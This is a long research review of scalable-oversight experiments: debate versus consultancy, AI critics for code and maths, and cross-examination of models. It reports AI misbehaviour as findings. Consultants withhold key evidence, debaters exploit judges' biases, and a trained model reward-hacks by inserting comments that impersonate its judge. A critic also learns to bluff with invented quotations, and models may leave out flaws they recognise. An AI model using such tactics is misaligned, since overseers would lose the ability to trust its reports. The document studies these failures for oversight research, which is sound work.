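Unlike a journal referee, someone deciding whether to use an AI's design may work outside the field and have far less knowledge of the design than the AI has. Researchers have tried to recreate this gap in experiments. Each experiment needs a question the judge cannot answer alone, an AI or a person who can answer it, and ground truth, meaning a known correct answer for scoring the judge's verdict.

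Some experimenters create a knowledge gap by hiding a text from the judge. The judge sees a question about a short story and two possible answers, but only the debaters or the consultant can read the story. Because the story is fiction, the judge is unlikely to know the answer already. However, the judge lacks only the text, and could answer easily after reading it. Other experimenters choose subjects that few people know, such as surgery, contract law or the invented language Lojban. This is closer to a real difference in expertise, but some participants will know part of the answer, so the experimenters record their opinions beforehand.

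In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with a language model did better than the model alone or people without it, both on factual exam questions and on questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. This looked like early evidence that people can find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

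*Confirmation bias* reports a less encouraging reanalysis of the conversations. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. They may have answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they did not. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything they know. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the figures don't show that questioning did harm. On the stories, the length of the conversation made no clear difference.

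### Hidden stories

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used people in place of advanced AIs. Most of their 19 participants were students on New York University's debate team. In debates, two people who had read a science fiction story defended different answers to a question about it. In consultancies, one person defended an answer chosen at random. Debaters and consultants could quote short passages, which software certified as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although a debate showed them only 3.5% of the story on average.

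In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The consultant answered selectively, and nobody else was there to supply the missing passage. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater did not use the evidence well. Judges also ended a quarter of the failed debates after a single round, before either side could reply to the other.

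Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Each judge assigned a probability *p* to the right answer and scored log₂ *p*, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by answering "fifty-fifty" and stopping at once. The consultancy average was lower mainly because confident mistakes reduce the score so much. A judge who gives the right answer only a 1% chance scores −6.6.

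With GPT-4 as debater and consultant instead, judges were no more accurate after debates (78%) than after consultancies (80%). GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved debates between language models by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges were less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

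Khan and colleagues also let some human judges question the debaters after each round. These judges were no more accurate than those who only read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, because questions should let judges direct a debate towards whatever they are unsure about. In consultancy, judges again reached wrong verdicts most often because they failed to draw out key quotes from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

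A judge who hasn't read the story has little idea which passage to ask for, which was Wentworth's worry about people who do not know what to ask. An opponent who has read it can quote the passage. But the debates lasted only three rounds, and each speaker already had an opponent challenging them, so the result does not show that questions are useless to a judge who has no other help.

These debates also relied on certified quotes. Khan and colleagues expected that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported that answer. For an artifact, the nearest equivalent is a test result the judge can trust, but for many hidden effects nobody has run the test.

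### Why the baseline decides the verdict

In both studies, judges did better with debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this baseline as a worst case of training on human approval, which can teach a model to sound right whether or not it is. The even split also gives researchers as many wrong answers to study as right ones. A judge who believes everything the consultant says will be right 50% of the time.

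In open consultancy, the AI defends the answer it prefers, so a judge who always accepts that answer will be right as often as the AI. This baseline is much harder to beat if the AI is good. If the AI is right a fraction *a* of the time, and the judge accepts a fraction *r* of its right answers and rejects a fraction *w* of its wrong ones, the judge's accuracy is *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*.

In the consultancies between people that Michael and colleagues ran, dishonest consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time, so the judges rejected wrong answers 60% of the time (*w* = 0.6). If half the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that the judges accepted right answers about 88% of the time (*r* ≈ 0.88). If they judged a consultant who was right 90% of the time in the same way, they would be right only about 85% of the time, and would do better to believe everything.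 Their scrutiny would help only if the consultant were right less than about 83% of the time. The 84% accuracy that judges reached with debate is also lower than the 90% they would get by simply trusting an AI that is right 90% of the time.

Open consultancy is the fairer baseline if the concern is ordinary mistakes, because many people would otherwise simply trust the AI. But an AI that conceals things when it has something to gain might be right about thousands of harmless matters and wrong about the one important matter. Its average accuracy would then be a poor guide to that case, and the share of wrong answers that the judge catches would matter most. An experiment can address both concerns if it reports the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers.

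In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with both forms of consultancy, using weaker language models as judges. According to *Confirmation bias*, when the AI had chosen its own side, judges were not consistently more accurate overall with debate than with open consultancy. They did better with debate when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, and worse when it had chosen the right one.

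### Checking an answer after hearing it

*Confirmation bias* also describes two experiments in which people tried to improve on open consultancy. In one, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine or Lojban with the help of GPT-3.5. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model, asked directly, answered exactly three of the four correctly. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before talking to the model. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. Neither group beat the model's own 75%. The paired arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong.

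The researchers had advised all participants on how to cross-examine the model, for example by asking about each answer separately in a fresh conversation. In 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, the participant still answered correctly. In 40 of these, the participant had noticed contradictions in the model's answers, worked out the correct answer from what it said, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. Questioning can therefore expose mistakes, but it did so in only about a fifth of the 192 cases. An AI whose false answers were consistent with each other would be harder to catch this way.

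The other experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Ten people who did their own research without AI also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers.

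On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no contradiction is a good reason for confidence only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake, and these searches often would not have. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the points it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. People who look for problems in a design, code or a biological sequence by following suggestions from the AI that made it could be falsely reassured in the same way.

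*Confirmation bias* reports that no protocol was known to have beaten open consultancy in a published test with human judges and a frontier model. Its own experiments tested only simple forms of help, so they do not show that a longer debate would fail.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Some judges already accepted the scientific consensus, and others doubted it. Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and the benefit was greater for those who accepted the consensus. When judges in that group started with a wrong answer and kept it, consultancy raised their confidence about twice as much as debate did.

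In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which people's opinions are probably weaker, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs. Their five experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom started with the wrong general idea, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements on a narrower point, such as whether the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only researched them. Most then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while the others questioned a single copy, which defended a statement the researchers assigned to it. Everyone then chose between the two statements again.

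| What participants did | Right at first | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
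| Majority vote in groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

The improvements were statistically significant only for the plain debate and the two kinds of vote. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the plain debate, 19 switched to the right answer (35%), while 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one (11%). After consultancy, 16 of 39 people switched from wrong to right (41%) and 18 of 41 from right to wrong (44%). Consultancy changed more people's minds than debate did, but did not make their answers more accurate overall. It also raised their average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

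This is good evidence that debate can change people's minds selectively, which the cross-examiners of children mostly failed to do. But the improvement was modest. After the debate, 42% of participants were wrong, including more than half of those who had started with the wrong general idea. The consultancy group also started from a higher level, and chance could easily explain the gap between the two groups' final scores. The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them. Because the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, the experiment does not show whether debate would beat open consultancy.

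In a reanalysis, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into artificial groups of three and counted their answers as votes. If each member is independently right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*² × (3 − 2*p*). With *p* at 57.6%, that is about 61%, close to the observed 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident people improved accuracy slightly. But if *p* is below 50%, the majority is right less often than a single member, so voting offers little protection against a mistake that most judges share. Groups in which most members had started with the wrong general idea reached only 41.7% accuracy by majority vote. Actual discussion made people more confident without making them noticeably more accurate.

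### AI models as judges

People cannot read every debate an AI company might want to run, so developers would like weaker models to judge stronger ones. Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges on the same subjects. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and debate was no better than consultancy for that model.

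The stronger judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they could learn little from a debate. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments had much more to gain because they could not have known what was in the hidden story. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that debate was little better than asking the judge directly when the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see.

Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a right or wrong general belief about the subject, to imitate people with mistaken opinions. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told each model to answer from its assigned point of view but also to change its mind for good reasons. A model that kept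 a wrong belief may just have been playing its assigned role.

Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. The makeup of a panel mattered more than its size. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In the Claude panels, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, and judges in the majority only 5%. Agreement among copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right.

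### Debates designed to sway the judge

A debate helps only if the better argument wins. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether it does, using detective stories with a known culprit. Each of 369 people read one debate, in which one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had one AI, sometimes the truthful one and sometimes the other, present its case in a way meant to exploit a known bias in human judgment.

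Verdicts moved by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only debates in which the manipulation had already swayed at least one AI judge, so its average effect may be smaller. They also instructed the AIs to argue this way, so the experiment does not measure how often an AI would learn to do so by itself.

The order of speaking made a bigger difference. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about 52% overall, barely better than guessing. Their confidence did not predict their accuracy, and the most confident participants were right less than half the time. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, by contrast, when verdicts with less than 75% confidence were discarded, 94% of the rest were correct. People deciding whether to act on an artifact therefore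 cannot assume that a judge who is confident after a debate is right.

Of the many participants who explained their verdicts, nine relied mainly on a contradiction or inconsistency, and all nine were right. Eight of them had read a manipulated debate, and only two of these sided with the manipulated debater, compared with 63% of the other participants who gave reasons. This fits the idea that cross-examination works by exposing contradictions, but the group is very small. All nine had read the easiest story, on which 72% of participants were right, so nine people picked at random from its readers would all be right about 5% of the time. The 56 people who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, but those among them who had read manipulated debates sided with the manipulated debater about as often as everyone else.

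### Questions that nobody has asked

All of these experiments give the judge a question and two possible answers, one of which is right. This makes the verdicts easy to score, but it also spares the judge much of the work that someone facing an opaque artifact would have to do. The experimenters have already noticed that the question matters, and in a debate they have also assigned someone to argue for the right answer. In the fusion generator case, the equivalent would have been to ask the user whether the design could become a bomb and have one AI argue that it could.

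The hidden stories also contain the evidence that settles each question, so an honest debater only has to find it, but the evidence for a design's hidden effect may not exist until somebody runs an experiment. A judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing, whereas someone who asks what else a design might do has no list of answers to guess from.

In these experiments, the closest parallel to a design's hidden effect is the passage that a dishonest consultant leaves out. Judges often failed to obtain that passage, even though they knew the question and the two possible answers, and knew that the consultant might be defending the wrong one. A person who accepts a design because it works may not know any of these things.

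## Experiments with AI critics on code and reasoning tasks

A judge who doesn't know what to ask may do better with a critic that examines the artifact. Researchers have tested critics mostly on programs, puzzles and mathematics, because they can check the critic by running the program or looking up the answer.

### The first critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. For example, one critique was that a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When a summary was deliberately misleading, readers found the flaw its writer had planted 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

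Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model's critiques mention every flaw it can recognise. Their models could also judge whether an answer was flawed without writing a critique. The researchers had a model write two answers and compared two ways of picking the better one. They could use the model's verdicts, or have it write critiques and let a person decide how serious these were. For summaries and one type of logic puzzle, using the verdicts led to better choices, so the verdicts must have contained information that the critiques left out. For addition and a reading test, using the critiques led to better choices. The gap between what models could recognise and what their critiques mentioned showed no clear trend towards closing in larger models.

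This could mean that the model is withholding flaws it knows about. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might instead recognise the style of a writer whose summaries tended to be poor, without having found a flaw in the summary it is judging. Either way, a judge has reason to look further when a critic rates an artifact as probably flawed but names no flaw.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, and used people's ratings of critiques to train a critic called CriticGPT. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than experienced human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. The reviewers made fewer comments than the critics and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

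However, the critics reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Critiques with more complaints were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. When contractors edited the critic's list, they caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

The harm from invented flaws depends on how common real ones are. Suppose a critic reports a flaw in 80% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. If half of all programs are faulty, four out of five reports are about a faulty program. If only one program in a hundred is faulty, about one report in 26 is. After that many false alarms, people may well stop listening to the critic, as William_S feared. McAleese and colleagues evaluated critics on programs with known bugs, so their main results don't show how often a critic would report a flaw in a sound program.

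OpenAI researchers tested CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated such answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. A critic can therefore be useful even if most of its complaints are minor or wrong, as long as someone has time to check them.

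Another approach is to make the maker's work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that a much smaller model could evaluate. They found a trade-off between getting the answer right and making the solution easy to follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form, and reports that this avoids the trade-off. A clearer derivation helps most in fields such as mathematics, where the derivation determines whether the answer is right.

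### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. The strong model first wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, then read the answer and decided for itself whether to agree. Both sides argued for their positions, and the weaker model decided whether the answer was right. Unlike the judges in the hidden-story experiments, this judge could see the whole problem and the answer.

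The experiment used 976 programming problems, scored with hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the maker defended its own answer without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judges with macro-F1 because a judge that accepts everything can still score high on accuracy. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts them all is 80% accurate but catches no mistakes. A judge that accepts 72 of the right answers and catches 12 of the 20 mistakes is only slightly more accurate, at 84%.

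Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores for right answers and wrong answers. F1 is twice the number of answers the judge correctly put in a category, divided by the number it put there plus the number that belonged there. The judge that accepts everything scores 2 × 80 ÷ (100 + 80), or 0.89, on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. The more careful judge scores 2 × 72 ÷ (80 + 80), or 0.90, on right answers and 2 × 12 ÷ (20 + 20), or 0.60, on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.75. Their accuracies are much closer, at 80% and 84%.

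The table shows the five pairings of models. Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and gpt-oss models are open models from OpenAI. The last two columns show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves, according to a review of their written explanations.

| Task | Maker and critic | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) | Own check, consultancy | Own check, debate |
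|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, and they consider this the more reliable estimate. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critics evidently helped these judges tell right answers from wrong ones instead of just making them more sceptical. Opposing experts mostly failed to do this for mock jurors. A second consultant defending its own separate answer did not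 produce the same improvement on code, so the benefit did not come simply from using more computing power.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps if the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer, and if the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the two pairings that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge, or better by less than a point, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present.

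They caution that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. Because both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, the experiment cannot show whether both are necessary. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, which alone might explain the results.

A further test supports the idea that the critic has to be better than the judge. When the researchers had Qwen3.5-122B judge the code debates instead of the smaller Qwen model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The gain shrank because the stronger judge did much better than the smaller one without debate, while results with debate stayed about the same.

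The evidence that judges check the critic's claims is weaker. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of it, which would also happen if they just copied it. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of a category it labels correctly) of 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. But the researchers concluded that the judges were probably in large part accepting the critic's verdict without checking it, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves. If so, the decision is only as trustworthy as the critic, and these critics had no reason to hide anything.

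The June update also added mathematics problems, and debate now beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. One of the new gains was on mathematics, where the gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 with debate and 0.68 with consultancy. But it also scored 0.75 when it saw only the answer, without any arguments, so the critic only offset the harm done by the maker's defense.

A commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly split between acceptance and rejection. The researchers replied that, for the three pairings that improved in the original experiment, debate also raised plain accuracy by 8 to 11 points and the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones by 13 to 14 points. A judge that guesses scores 50% on this average however often it accepts, so a more even split of verdicts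 would not raise it by itself. The commenter also thought that a critic that is free to agree is more like an assistant to the judge than an opponent, and that safety research needs to test the adversarial case.

Replies between the two sides added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. In a preliminary test with one Qwen model, Elasky and colleagues also let judges ask questions, which had no significant effect on accuracy. Khan and colleagues found much the same with human judges. One independent critique seems to provide most of the benefit with less computation when the task is to decide on a single finished answer.

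The known answers can also be wrong. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges appeared to approve 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers attributed much of this to faults in the tasks. AI reviewers, drawing on the debates, flagged problems with the instructions or tests in 57% of the tasks. One test required three files to have the same name, which a real file system would not allow, so it failed programs that sensibly gave the files different names. When a critic and a test disagree, the test may therefore be worth checking.

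### Training a model against a critic

Developers can also use a critic while training a model. They often reward a model when an AI judge approves of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. In an earlier experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained models to debate questions about stories, with each side assigned an answer to defend.

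In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. They used the correct answers to measure progress but not to reward the model, since developers would not have such answers for the tasks where they most need this kind of oversight.

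In the baseline, the judge saw only the maker's solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played the critic and wrote a short critique, which the judge read before deciding. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the maker, the maker scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so one's score could rise only if the other's fell.

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

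With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak. The peak was 74.7%, against 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model directly for correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and a perfect one. The difference at the peak is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain it is. They consider the lasting accuracy more important, because a developer without known answers cannot tell when to stop training. Lasting accuracy would therefore be an advantage with opaque artifacts.

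The critic did not become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. Some of its complaints were about steps that the maker had really skipped, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew long and the critic won almost every debate. The researchers therefore penalised critiques above a limit of at most 150 words. They think that training with debate will teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way like this. But a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

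Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by having it answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first. The critic then learned to bluff, routinely inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the maker had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the maker reply brought its accuracy close to the level reached with the stronger judge. Replies may have made no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues because their critics were free to agree and had not learned to win by any means, so the maker had fewer false accusations to answer.

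In another test, the researchers told the maker to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy eventually reached about the same peak as before. This is encouraging, but they note that the test is mild. A model that misleads people because of its training may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

Finally, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the correct answers. When they rewarded it for reaching the correct verdict itself, it learned to classify solutions fairly well. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to persuade. Saunders and colleagues had found that a model may recognise a flaw without stating it. Kenton and colleagues' result suggests that a critic that can recognise a flaw may also struggle to convince a weaker judge of it.

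### Whether makers and critics share blind spots

In a trial with mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues saw a critic endorse the maker's wrong answer. The maker, Qwen3.5-122B, answered 300 to a problem about giving candies to 25 students. The critic, which was the same model, verified the arithmetic and called the derivation sound, but it did not properly test the maker's interpretation of the problem.

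A critic from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would probably match more than 33% of the time.

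Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in that set and 7 in a larger one. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Models overrated less accurate models when grading them, because they marked wrong answers as right whenever they had made the same mistake.

A similar pattern appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from different companies, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, although on different questions.

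What matters for oversight is how often both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

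Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Choosing a critic from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the shared share to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 10% of false claims, both accept 4.2%. In this example, making the models more accurate helps considerably more than making them more varied.

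Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations in 15 open models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity rather than its written answers. With one type of classifier, pairs from the same family had an average correlation of 0.36 and both models accepted 9.8% of false claims, while pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26 and both accepted 8.9%. With another type, pairs from different families again had a lower correlation, but both models accepted slightly more false claims than in same-family pairs, 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The less accurate model in a pair disagreed with only about two-fifths of the other's mistakes, so most of those mistakes would have gone unnoticed.

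These models judged fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges text that another has written. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the task. A developer choosing a critic would therefore learn more by testing specific pairs of models on the kind of artifact to be reviewed than by checking that the models come from different companies.

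Shared mistakes are a bigger problem for voting than for criticism. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Voting discards a correct answer held by only a few models, while a critic can explain why it is correct. If the judge can check that explanation, only one critic needs to be right. With 15 critics, though, the judge would also have more invented flaws to sort through.

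Training a critic to oppose the model that produced the work can reward it for reporting problems, even if it is a copy of that model, but the training doesn't give it any new information about the work. A model from another company may add a little information. But developers train their models on much of the same published text, so both models may miss a harm that nobody has written about yet, as people once missed the harm from leaded petrol.

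## Asking the model about its own work: consistency checks and self-reports

A critic usually sees only the finished artifact. The model that made it may also have a record of the work in its context, including tests that failed, requirements it dropped and shortcuts it took. A judge can ask the model about this record and about what the artifact will do once people use it.

Users can ask a model about its conduct, such as whether it edited a test so that its program would pass, or about the effects of what it made, such as whether a hinge will crack after ten years. The conduct has already happened and software may have logged it, but the effects have to be predicted. A model can be completely honest about its conduct and still be wrong about the effects, or never have considered them. Researchers have mostly tested whether models get facts right and whether they admit what they did, so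 the results apply only indirectly to hidden effects.

### One model cross-examines another

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) used language models to automate cross-examination. They reasoned that a model that makes a false claim will probably contradict it elsewhere. One model, the examiner, questions the model that made the claim, the examinee. The same model can play both roles under different instructions.

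1. The examiner receives the claim and writes a first set of questions, which the examinee answers one at a time.
2. The examiner reads the answers and decides whether to ask more. This continues until it has no further questions or reaches a limit of five rounds.
3. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the examinee named Hymenaeus and described Hera as the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner concluded that the original claim was wrong.

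Cohen and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of four collections of factual questions. In one version of their method, ChatGPT examined its own claims three times by asking about related facts, then went with the majority verdict. It caught 76–84% of the false claims, and 82–87% of the claims it rejected were false, which implies that it also rejected roughly 3–15% of the correct claims. Just asking "Are you sure?" caught only 18–36% of the false ones.

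The examiner did even better with claims from ChatGPT when it had been told to answer falsely, rejecting 87–99% of them. But that instruction applied only to the claim, so ChatGPT probably answered the later questions normally. A model that adjusted all its answers to fit the false claim would be harder to catch.

Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Examiner*, applied the idea to explanations. Their system takes a multiple-choice question, a model's answer and its explanation, and looks for follow-up questions that could expose a contradiction:

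1. It breaks the question and the explanation into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "donating items – is – giving items".
2. It looks for statements that involve one of the possible answers or that share a term.
3. It turns these into yes-or-no questions and works out which reply would be consistent with the explanation.
4. It puts the questions to the model and compares the replies with the expected ones.

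One question described a charity dinner where a Jewish guest was donating items for auction and a Sikh guest was handing out flyers, and asked who was giving. The model explained that the Jewish guest was giving items, but then chose the Sikh guest. The system produced the follow-up question "Is donating items giving?" The model would have to answer no to be consistent with its choice. The questions came from a dataset about social bias, where a contradiction may be a sign of a bias that is missing from the explanation.

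The best version of the system produced a follow-up question that earned top marks from human evaluators 45.0% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the best method that used only a language model. The system produced no question 30.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the other method. Among the questions produced, about 64% of the system's and 41% of the other method's earned top marks. Each version worked from only 20 starting questions, so the difference is uncertain. The evaluators rated the quality of the questions, so the results do not show how often the questions would expose a real bias.

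### When wrong answers agree

A contradiction between two answers means that at least one is wrong, but answers that agree may both be wrong. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of their examinations. In about 80% of those where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one follow-up question incorrectly. They suggest that in such cases the model has learned a large set of false facts that are consistent with each other.

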